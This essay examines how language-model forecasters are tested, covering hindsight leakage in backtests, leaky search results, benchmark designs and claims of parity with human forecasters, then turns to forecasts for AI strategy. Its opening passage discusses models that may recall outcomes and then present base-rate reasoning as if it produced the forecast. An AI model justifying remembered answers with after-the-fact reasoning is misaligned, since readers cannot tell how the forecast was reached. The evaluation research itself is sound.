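Readers cannot tell from a model's explanation whether it remembered the answer. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, an automated check found that at least 98% of their explanations contained no information from after the pretend date. Some exceptions were obvious, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and noted that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified.

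Other cases are ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, explaining that ceasefires within a year are rare and that 10–20% was a sensible starting point. Li and colleagues think the model probably already knew the outcome and used this reasoning to justify it. They may be right, but 4% was also a reasonable forecast for someone who knew nothing about 2023. A model's explanation can look the same whether it derived the forecast from a base rate or cited the base rate afterwards to justify it.

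### Search results from the future

Some backtests rely on the date filters of ordinary search engines to prevent leakage, but publishers edit pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January–September 2024. One result dated 14 January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

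Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page in the results is old. The same researchers searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and the top results concerned US politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

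In a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 post that announced a forecasting bot, the writer Gwern Branwen explained how search rankings can leak the outcome of an event. If Israel attacks Iran, older articles predicting an attack will rise in the rankings and articles that dismissed the idea will sink. A model that reads the top results will then make a good forecast because the rankings reflect what happened. Precedents probably have the same problem. Once commentators have compared an event with a past case, a search engine will associate the two, and an agent in a backtest will find the precedent more easily than anyone could have before the event.

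Removing pages that obviously reveal the outcome helps, but it can also introduce bias. An article may have made a wrong prediction before its publisher updated it. That prediction would have misled a forecaster at the time, but the model avoids the mistake if the article is deleted. A frozen archive, like the one behind BTF-2, prevents later edits but not biased ranking, because the software that ranks the pages may have learned from later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with older software or by simple word counts, though this makes search worse.

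### Questions written with the answer in view

Sometimes a model can infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a backtest. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 uses the question in a backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can know the answer only if it is no. A model that realises it is taking a backtest can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

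Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 backtest by Danny Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% of those in another benchmark, PROPHET, needed no forecasting for this reason. The effect on a score is modest. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.186 answered 3.8% of typical questions perfectly, its score would improve to 0.179. At 10%, it would improve to 0.167, which is enough to matter in a close comparison between models.

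Questions that researchers generate from news articles have a worse problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened, including details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One such benchmark includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of its questions are this specific, though they admit the judgment is subjective. Even weak classifiers with no real forecasting ability got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

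News coverage also determines which questions are missing. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and a question generator will never produce a question about its earnings that autumn. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and most forecasters would have been surprised that the company earned nothing. Precedents have the same gap, because a bill that died quietly leaves fewer articles for a search tool to find than one that passed.

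Known outcomes also influence which forecaster looks best. If the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that could go either way, a forecaster who honestly says 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who answers every question as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. If several entrants bet in different directions, one of them will rank first, and its luck will look like skill. Testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own major uncertainty, makes this kind of luck less likely to last.

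### Judges who know the ending

Many tests of judgment have no yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to assess the answers. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run an imaginary company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In each period, the model received a dated briefing and decided what the company should build. The same model, acting as judge, then revealed what had happened, scored the decision and wrote the next briefing. Six periods had already ended, so the judge could compare the decisions in those periods with history.

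In all four of Ghosh's simulation runs, the company's total score rose over the historical periods, by 1.4 to 2.6 points out of 100 per period, as though it were learning from experience. But the part of the score that measured how well the company had avoided hindsight fell as the totals rose, with a correlation of −0.58. The company may have done better in later periods partly because the model was recalling what happened.

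In all 24 historical periods, the judge also rated the company higher for recognizing coming changes than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for example, a staff memo included a proposal to rank web pages by what people click on. The board chose to build a system for exchanging business documents and later abandoned the ranking idea. Ghosh interprets such cases as evidence that the company sees more than it acts on, as real firms often do. Hindsight is a simpler explanation. The staff wrote three memos per period with two proposals each, and a judge who knows that search engines became very profitable can pick out whichever proposal came closest to what happened.

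The briefings have a similar weakness. Even if every fact in a 1996 briefing comes from before 1996, an author who knows what happened later will tend to include the facts that turned out to matter. Ghosh calls this briefing-selection leakage.

### Precedents that fit only in retrospect

Someone who already knows how the target case ended can nearly always find a precedent that matches it. Suppose a forecaster lists ten past cases, each with an independent 30% chance of having ended the same way as the target. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An evaluator who knows the outcome can then find real similarities between that case and the target, because any two large events have some.

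Similarity ratings offer the same freedom. In the AI law example, swapping the ratings for recombinant DNA and germ-line editing moved the forecast from 45% to 75%. If Congress passes a law, the 75% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 and the 45% forecast gets 0.30. An evaluator who set the ratings after the vote could therefore change apparent skill a lot without changing any facts about the precedents.

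Hindsight is a reason to distrust evidence that a model finds apt analogies for past events. In *Past Meets Present*, for instance, the models could see how each event ended when they chose an analogy for it. The only reliable protection is to record the analogies and their ratings before anyone knows the outcome.

### Claims of parity with human forecasters

Several teams have used backtests to claim that their systems forecast about as well as people. These are the Brier scores for three of the systems, including later tests:

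| System | Test | System | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | Original backtest | 0.179 | 0.149 (Metaculus and other crowds) |
| FiveThirtyNine, 2024 | Retest on 324 newer questions | 0.195 | 0.141 (Metaculus crowd) |
| AIA Forecaster, 2025 | ForecastBench backtest | 0.108 | 0.111 (superforecasters) |
| AIA Forecaster, 2025 | Backtest on busy prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 (market price) |
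| AIA Forecaster, 2025 | Live test on 64 markets | 0.100 | 0.111 (market price) |

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* reports that its system came near the crowd's accuracy and sometimes surpassed it. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* calls it the best of four such papers but objects to that summary, because the paper treats a difference of 0.02 between models and an unskilled baseline as large, while its own system trailed the crowd by 0.03. FutureSearch sells forecasting systems and declared an interest, but this objection uses the paper's own figures. The questions that needed no forecasting would have improved the system's score slightly, so the true gap may have been a little wider.

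Another of the four papers, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, had a problem unrelated to leakage. It used 31 questions and counted two groups of forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By that standard, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, was equivalent to someone who always answered 50% and so scored 0.25.

#### FiveThirtyNine

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced a bot built on GPT-4o for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, they reported 87.7% accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% gets the same credit as one of 99%.

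Readers found two ways the bot could have learned outcomes. One reader searched for "Israel attack on Iran", limited the results to before October 2023, and got an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran by May 2024. Danny Halawi showed that GPT-4o could report that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the House in late October 2023, the subject of another test question, although the bot's developers had assumed a knowledge cutoff of October.

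Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, which puts the bot about midway between the crowd and the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%. The bot had appeared to match the crowd in the original test, but it did clearly worse in this one. Harder questions alone cannot explain the gap, because the crowd faced the same questions. Some readers wanted a second replication before trusting the retest, and it doesn't show which leak caused the original result.

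#### AIA Forecaster

Researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater took leakage much more seriously. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents search and forecast separately. A supervising agent then looks up the facts they disagree on, and a formula pushes the probabilities further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and superforecasters scored 0.1110.

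The team had a language model check search results for information from after the question date, and people audited 502 of its decisions. The checker caught 16 leaks, missed nine and raised 65 false alarms. From this, the team estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 30 results would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. But leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many would not give away the answer.

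When Alur and colleagues removed every forecast that the checker had flagged, the Brier score, measured here without the supervisor or the final formula, rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters.

The second check is less severe than the label "worst-case" suggests. Replacing a typical forecast with 50% adds about 0.13 to the error on that question, so a change of 0.0007 in the average error corresponds to two or three questions in 500. The check cannot detect leaks the checker missed, or old articles that rank highly because of later events.

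The final formula also affects the system's score more than the leaks do. Without it, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The researchers therefore applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' predictions, and the adjusted system still scored better.

A live test eliminates leakage. In August 2025 the team made forecasts on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111 (lower is better), but 64 markets were too few for the researchers to distinguish the two. Without search, the same system scored 0.3609, far worse than always answering 50%.

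The claim of parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore held up after every correction, though the team's own harder test narrowed it. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from busy markets, the system trailed the market price by 0.015. The 2024 claims were wrong about the systems of the time, but live tests in 2026 have since put the best systems close to the best human forecasters.

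### Removing hindsight by design

Checking for leaks one at a time cannot show that none remain, so several researchers have tried to build tests in which the model could not know the outcome or could not use what it knew.

#### Disguised names and dates

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) turned five real events into fictional ones. The real events include the US dispute over TikTok, a conflict between the United States and Iran, and the escalation of US tariffs under Donald Trump. The researchers replaced every name and shifted all the dates in an event by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. They then asked three language models to identify the original, and released an event only if none of them could.

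Models read the disguised story up to some date and forecast what came next. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 75.0 out of 100, where always answering 50% scores 50. A baseline that based its forecasts on how often similar events had happened earlier in the same story scored 53.8 on the probability questions.

When the researchers restored the real names and dates, the probability score rose by an average of only 1.0 point. They conclude that the models did not depend on recognising the event. But the score would also have barely changed if the models had already recognised the disguised stories, because the real names would have added nothing. The audit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, since a model may draw on memories of events it cannot identify, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this happens.

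The disguise also doesn't remove hindsight from the questions. Wang and colleagues' software wrote them with access to the whole story, and it made up events to balance the real ones. Models averaged 76.1 on the invented events and 60.3 on the real ones. The models may tend to doubt that any particular event will happen, or the invented events may be easy to spot.

Disguising an event removes some information that a forecaster would legitimately use. A model that doesn't know that a legislature is the US Congress cannot look up how often Congress overrides vetoes. The results are also limited because they cover only five events, and scores varied widely between them.

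#### Simulated worlds

A computer simulation can produce events that nobody has written about. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-building game, a disease model and FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilisations compete. They paused each world, gave 24 models a written report on it and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the world 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probability *q* of each event, which is impossible with real events because they happen only once. If a city caught fire in 200 replays, *q* was 20%, and a forecast *f* could be scored by (*f* − *q*)².

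On the FreeCiv questions whose true probability lay between 5% and 95%, no model beat a forecast based on how often each kind of event had happened in the other simulated games. This base rate had an average error of 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model and 0.141 for the average model. The comparison favours the base rate, since the models never saw the other games. In the city simulation, where each city's own history was more informative, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate on questions in the same range. Nine models also beat it on FreeCiv events with a probability of 5% or less, but they were the models that gave the lowest forecasts overall.

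The models also received a new fact about some FreeCiv games and could revise their forecasts. On the questions where the fact mattered most, they moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved by the wrong amount so often that, on average, revising did not improve their forecasts. This measures poor weighing more cleanly than any backtest can.

It is less clear how far such results apply outside the games. The models' ranking in the games agreed closely with two real-world leaderboards (correlations of 0.90 and 0.86) and weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). After Lee and colleagues allowed for general ability, none of the three relationships was statistically clear. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, which used only FreeCiv, warned that the benchmark could not replace real-world tests. A simulated civilisation's past does not include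 Munich or recombinant DNA, so a model's knowledge of real history is of little use there.

#### Staged historical cutoffs

If a model's apparent skill comes from memory, it should drop once the test moves past the end of the training text. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, applied this idea to astronomy. A model proposed research questions from papers published before a cutoff date, and a judge checked whether later papers addressed them. Mao saved the questions in a permanent file before looking at later papers, and ran the test at four cutoff dates between 2010 and 2024. The last test period began after the model's training text ended.

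At every date, later astronomers gave some attention to nearly all the questions a language model wrote on its own. These questions were also closer in wording to the later papers than those from any other method. But later papers answered them no more often than questions a program made by filling in random templates, and the rate was the same before and after the model's training cutoff. Mao attributes the close wording to memory, but memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the wording stayed close even in the period after the cutoff.

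Methods that first mapped the evidence in existing papers did better. In a comparison of 125 questions per method, later papers answered 39% of the questions from these methods and 15% of those from a language model alone.

The judging is the weak point. Two people who assessed the same questions agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leading language models agreed with each other much more, at 0.60, so checking one model judge against another would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. Mao reports that the differences between methods held up under three judges, but the percentages depend on the judge.

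Testing in stages leaves less usable data, because only the last period is free of contamination. Earlier periods are useful mainly for comparison with it. Frontier Autolab also moves through history in stages, but none of its historical periods is clean, because the training data of the model running the company in 1990 already covered the internet boom. The model is only instructed to observe the cutoff, and Li and colleagues found that such instructions leave much of the advantage from hindsight in place.

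#### Models trained on old text

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to train a model only on text from before a cutoff date. A reader commenting on FutureSearch's essay proposed training a large model on text from before 2014 and having it forecast the following decade. Researchers could immediately score its forecasts on thousands of resolved questions.

FutureSearch replied that then training the model on the results would cause problems, because it would partly learn what had happened instead of how to forecast. Paleka and colleagues note that training it on events in date order doesn't fully solve this. A model that has just learned about March gets practice at predicting April, but not the following year.

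Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date requires dating that text accurately, which is as hard as dating search results, and a single edited page could reveal an outcome. Each cutoff would need its own expensive training run. The model would also have read much less than current models, so a poor result might reflect its limited training data and not the difficulty of using analogies. It would also lack precedents from after the cutoff.

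### A fair test of analogies

A test of analogies only needs to hide the target case's outcome, so a current model can use everything it has read about precedents such as the recombinant DNA bills of 1977. Testing how well a model finds precedents requires a different design from testing how well it weighs them.

Testing whether models can find precedents requires real history, so simulated worlds won't work. The best option is a set of real questions written before their outcomes were known, with each model's precedents and ratings saved at the same time, as Mao did with research questions. Researchers could run the test live and score it as the questions resolve, or backtest recently resolved questions with a frozen archive. People could also judge the quality of the precedents, but only before the outcome.

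Disguising historical cases is a useful addition to other safeguards against contamination but a poor substitute for them. Removing names makes surface matches harder, so a model that still finds good precedents has probably recognised the case's structure. To guard against the model recognising the event itself, researchers could ask it to name the event and drop the cases it identifies, much as Green and Armstrong excluded experts who recognised a dispute. Recognition is a greater risk with a language model, which has read far more than any expert and may recognise a case without reporting it.

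Simulated worlds are, however, well suited to testing how a model weighs precedents. The other FreeCiv games can serve as precedents, since some are more similar to the target than others. Researchers could show a model reports on several of them, ask for a forecast, then swap one game for another and see how far the forecast moves. Because the true probability is known, they could tell whether it moved too much or too little. A model that can see the other games should at least match the base rate, a plain average of those games, which has an error of 0.074. A bad result would be a strong reason to doubt that the model weighs political precedents well, though a good result would not prove that it does.

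The only fair way to test analogies on older events, including the 1977 bills, would be to use models whose training text predates those events. Such models would be expensive and probably weak, so for now it is more attractive to wait for new questions to resolve.

Any real-world test would also have to be large. Suppose access to precedents improves a model's Brier score by 0.01, about the size of the gain from the base-rate prompt, and the per-question difference in error with and without precedents has a standard deviation of 0.1. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 780 questions (7.84 × 0.1² / 0.01²). FABENCH has 287. BTF-2 has 1,417, but they resolved in late 2025, so the answers may already appear in the training data of models trained on text from 2026.

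## Could these forecasts inform AI strategy?

Forecasts from language models could already help with some decisions about AI, mainly those that depend on what governments and companies will do in the next year or two. Historical precedent is a much worse guide to how fast AI will improve, and forecasters who relied on it would have badly underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026. For risks decades away, nobody can find out in time whether a forecaster has any skill.

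### Which decisions?

The main decisions in AI strategy are when to adopt safety measures, whether to regulate, whether to seek international agreements, and which research to fund. They differ in how far ahead the forecast must reach, how many precedents exist, and whether anyone will ever score the forecast.

| Decision | Example question | Horizon | Usable precedents | Will anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
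| Timing of a safety measure | Will an AI agent finish a software project lasting several weeks by June 2027? | Months | Few, but frequent measurements | Yes, soon |
| Regulation | Will Congress enact a frontier AI safety law by the end of 2028? | One to three years | A handful | Yes, once |
| International agreement | Will the US and China conclude a binding AI agreement by the end of 2031? | Five years | Dozens, most of them dissimilar | Yes, but too late for negotiators |
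| Research priorities | Which safety problem will turn out to matter most? | One to ten years | Many, with vague outcomes | Only if someone judges the answer |
| Long-run risk | Will AI cause a global catastrophe by 2100? | Decades | None that are close | Not in time to help |

A laboratory deciding when to adopt a safety measure can score dozens of short-range forecasts a year and stop using a system that does badly. But the best evidence suggests that a good short-range record doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost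 no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

Debate did not settle the long-run questions either. The participants had four months to discuss them and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

### Will the United States and China conclude a binding AI agreement?

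Suppose the question resolves yes if, by the end of 2031, the two governments have signed an agreement that obliges them under international law to do something about AI. A forecaster could look at the history of nuclear arms control, the two countries' own record on weapons, or their record on technology. The table divides each history into five-year periods and counts those in which the two sides signed a new agreement.

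| Reference class | Periods | Periods with a new agreement | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral limits on US and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arms or tests | 15 (1950–2024) | 6 | 41% |
| Bilateral limits on US and Chinese weapons | 9 (1980–2024) | 0 | 9% |
| US–Chinese agreements on technology, including trade and cooperation | 9 (1980–2024) | At least 4 | At least 45% |

The nuclear agreements date from 1972, 1974, 1976, 1979, 1987, 1991, 1993, 2002 and 2010. The technology agreements include two on civilian nuclear power (1985 and 2015), one on commercial satellite launches (1995) and the 2020 trade deal, which had a chapter on technology transfer.

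Even a careful forecaster could therefore start from 9% or 45%, and because of the reference class problem, no rule determines which is right. The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. The US Senate never approved the 1979 nuclear treaty, and the treaties of 1974 and 1976 did not take effect until 1990. Counting only agreements that took effect in the same period they were signed reduces the nuclear class from six successes to five, and the estimate to 35%.

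The causes of the nuclear treaties are a better guide than their average frequency. Washington and Moscow signed new limits in four of the five periods from 1970 to 1994, but in only two of the other ten. By 1970 their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither could expect to win the race soon, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

AI differs on both points. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't tell what its chips are computing, and a copied model fits on a few disks. The two countries may also disagree about who is ahead, and a government that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it. AI also has an enormous civilian market, unlike nuclear warheads, so limits would cost companies money in both countries.

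These differences lower the forecast based on the nuclear class. The technology class is also misleading, because its agreements mostly helped the two countries trade or cooperate. When they renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

The news from autumn 2026 is mildly encouraging. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that CBS News described as producing no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November the US Treasury secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump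 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Both steps have precedents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their arsenals until 1972. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and no binding text has followed in two years. However, a crisis can lead to agreements quickly. The hotline was set up eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within another two months. A serious AI incident could have a similar effect.

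A forecaster might give the US–Chinese weapons class three times the weight of the nuclear class, because it involves the two governments in question. The result is a 17% chance of an agreement that limits AI. If the question also accepts a binding agreement only to share information, the technology class becomes relevant. Giving it as much weight as the other two classes combined raises the forecast to 31%. Verification problems and commercial interests are reasons to lower both figures, perhaps to 10% and 25%.

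Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems a much narrower question, about the chance of a US–China treaty that would slow AI down and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. These figures are compatible with a 10% chance of some binding limit, since most agreements that limited AI would probably be less extensive than this treaty.

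Alexander, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, was dismayed by the forecasts but did not accept them. He argued that the question is unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves, and that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. Both points are fair, but someone could use them to reject almost any unwelcome forecast about AI. Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the systems' advice the first time it is inconvenient.

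The outcome won't settle who was right. If there is no treaty, a 1% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 10% forecast 0.01, a difference that means nothing on one question. The forecast also doesn't estimate how far a campaign would change the odds, which is what a campaigner most needs to know. Raising the chance of a valuable treaty from 1% to 3% could be worth a lot of money, while a campaign that left a 30% chance unchanged would be worth nothing.

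### AI progress has outrun its precedents

In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast AI's scores on three tests and whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
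| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because faster general progress would have raised all the scores together.

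Errors at such low probabilities can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million to prepare now, and needing it but not having it would cost $100 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 5%. If the need had depended on AI reaching olympiad-level mathematics, the experts' 8.6% forecast would have justified the expense, but the superforecasters' 2.3% would not.

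The tournament results don't show that historical analogies caused the underestimates, since people may have reasoned in other ways. Open problems in mathematics show more clearly how precedent failed. djbinder (2026) found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months of 2026. The previous record was four in a year. Any weighted average of past years would have predicted at most two in six months, a sixteenth of the actual number.

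Experts in the field were surprised too. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, the mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that they had considered one of them "complete science fiction".

A different reference class might have done better. djbinder says that the event has no precedent in the history of science and that the closest analogue is probably what happened to professional Go players after AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The comparison is about how it felt to the people involved, but it also suggests using fields in which AI had recently caught up with strong humans as the reference class. In Go, programs went from first beating a professional to dominating all of them in less than two years. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026,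 16 months after olympiad gold.

Forecasters could easily have dismissed that class beforehand, because the same climb took decades in chess. Anyone who now says Go was obviously the right precedent is relying on hindsight.

### Where the past was a better guide

Forecasters in the same tournament also erred in the other direction. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

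Across all resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. On climate technology, a crude outside view would have reduced some of the hype.

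History has been a better guide to the adoption of AI than to its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Someone who had studied how slowly hospitals replace staff, and how many duties radiologists have besides reading scans, would have doubted his forecast without knowing anything about neural networks.

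Announcements by AI companies also make poor reference classes, because the companies choose what to announce. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI's October results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted, or 9%. An earlier announcement had reported a rate of 45%, which would have implied about 1,800 results if used as a base rate. The 372 were still extraordinary, so a sceptic who relied on mathematical history could have forecast too few results, and an enthusiast who relied on the earlier announcement too many.

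Strategists should therefore separate questions about what AI can do from questions about what institutions will do with it. Recent measurements and their trend are a better guide to what AI can do than the history of other technologies. Precedents are more useful for questions about laws, treaties and hiring, where the people and procedures involved change slowly. They may become less useful there if AI systems come to do much of the work inside those institutions.

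### Tests that resemble strategic decisions

No test measures how well a model's precedents improve AI strategy. The two closest concern choosing between projects and choosing research directions.

#### Picking ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Both groups saw the same summaries of about 500 words, without the projects' names. They registered the forecasts while fundraising was still open, so the results could not have been in the models' training data.

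| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports that the best investor got about 60% of pairs right. Thirty projects is also a small sample, and the gap in correlation between Gemini and that investor could be luck (p = 0.063). The gap between Gemini and the managers was much clearer.

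Projects raised between $10 and about $480,000, so finding the few big successes mattered more to a funder than average accuracy. The 346 managers' top five picks raised 85% of what the best possible five would have raised, while the best investor's top five raised 50%.

The models' rankings also show how far models share mistakes. The stronger GPT-5 models' rankings each had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true order. If their mistakes were unrelated, their rankings would have a correlation of about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with each other. The actual correlations between GPT-5 models, excluding the smallest, were between 0.80 and 0.97, so the models must have shared most of their mistakes. If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.8, the five provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent forecasters. Combining the best model with others rarely helped, and the one gain, from adding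 GPT-5 Mini to Gemini, was too small to distinguish from luck.

This is encouraging for anyone who screens many similar proposals, such as a funder of safety research. But forecasting Kickstarter campaigns has advantages that choosing a safety agenda lacks. Kickstarter has run many thousands of campaigns, backers decide within weeks, and models have probably read a lot about what people like to buy.

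The paper also mentions newer work by Sen and colleagues in which models were better than people at picking the structurally correct analogy from competing alternatives. GPT-4 had been worse at this than business students, so models may now screen precedents better than the older experiments suggest.

#### Choosing research directions

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 500 tasks about AI research itself. The tasks are split equally between predicting which direction will gain momentum, finding the obstacle that holds back a line of work, ranking research options, and matching a project to a conference or journal. Each system could use only papers published before a cutoff, 30 September 2025 for most tasks. The researchers compared each system's answers with what the field did afterwards, mostly over the next three to six months.

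They tested four models, each working alone or inside three kinds of research agent. On average, the agents' answers matched later developments slightly better than those of the models alone (0.64 compared with 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1). Software trained to imitate human ratings also scored the agents' answers as more persuasive (0.65 compared with 0.60). The two scales are not strictly comparable, but scores rose more for persuasiveness than for matching later developments.

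For example, one planning agent ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that control a body, such as a robot) last among its options because the tools for it were immature. Its answer scored 0.89 for evidence because it supported the ranking well with earlier papers, but only 0.20 for matching what happened. In the reference answer, the same lack of good evaluation was the most important problem to solve. The agent found the right fact but drew the opposite conclusion from it, much as Bundy did when he listed France's weariness as a difference between France and the United States.

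Tian and colleagues then added a check after agents gathered evidence and before they decided. For example, an agent looking for an obstacle had to separate causes from symptoms before naming the obstacle. Scores for how well answers matched later developments rose by 0.028, more than the agents' average advantage over the models alone. Most of the gain came from answers that had been badly wrong without the check.

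However, *ForeSci* rewards predicting what researchers will work on, which is a questionable target for a strategist. A funder, for example, may want to know what researchers will wrongly neglect.

### Planning without a reliable date

In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They conclude that the methods are immature, partly because almost none of the forecasts have resolved, so nobody knows which forecasters are calibrated.

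The review cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken a year before. Changing the wording of the question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A planner who relied on the earlier median would have had to rewrite the plan a year later.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as defence planners do with unlikely but serious contingencies. They also recommend deciding in advance which events will trigger a change of plan, such as an AI system becoming able to finish a several-week software project on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Planners then don't need to predict the date of the event accurately. But if a safeguard takes a year to build and the trigger comes three months before the danger, they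 still need a forecast to start building in time.

They also want more conditional forecasts, such as how likely an agreement is if one side first offers inspections. Decision makers need these more than anything else in the review, but models are weak at conditional questions. History is little help, because we can see what followed the Cuban Missile Crisis but not what would have happened without it.

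Language models wrote most of the RAND text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. The recommendations are sensible, but the review argues for them without testing whether planners who follow them do better.

### Does a model's advice improve human forecasts?

Most strategists will consult a model rather than let it decide. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how such advice affects people by giving 991 participants six forecasting questions and an assistant to consult. One version of the assistant followed the practices of superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. A control group had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions.

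Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control. Surprisingly, bad advice helped about as much as good advice, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

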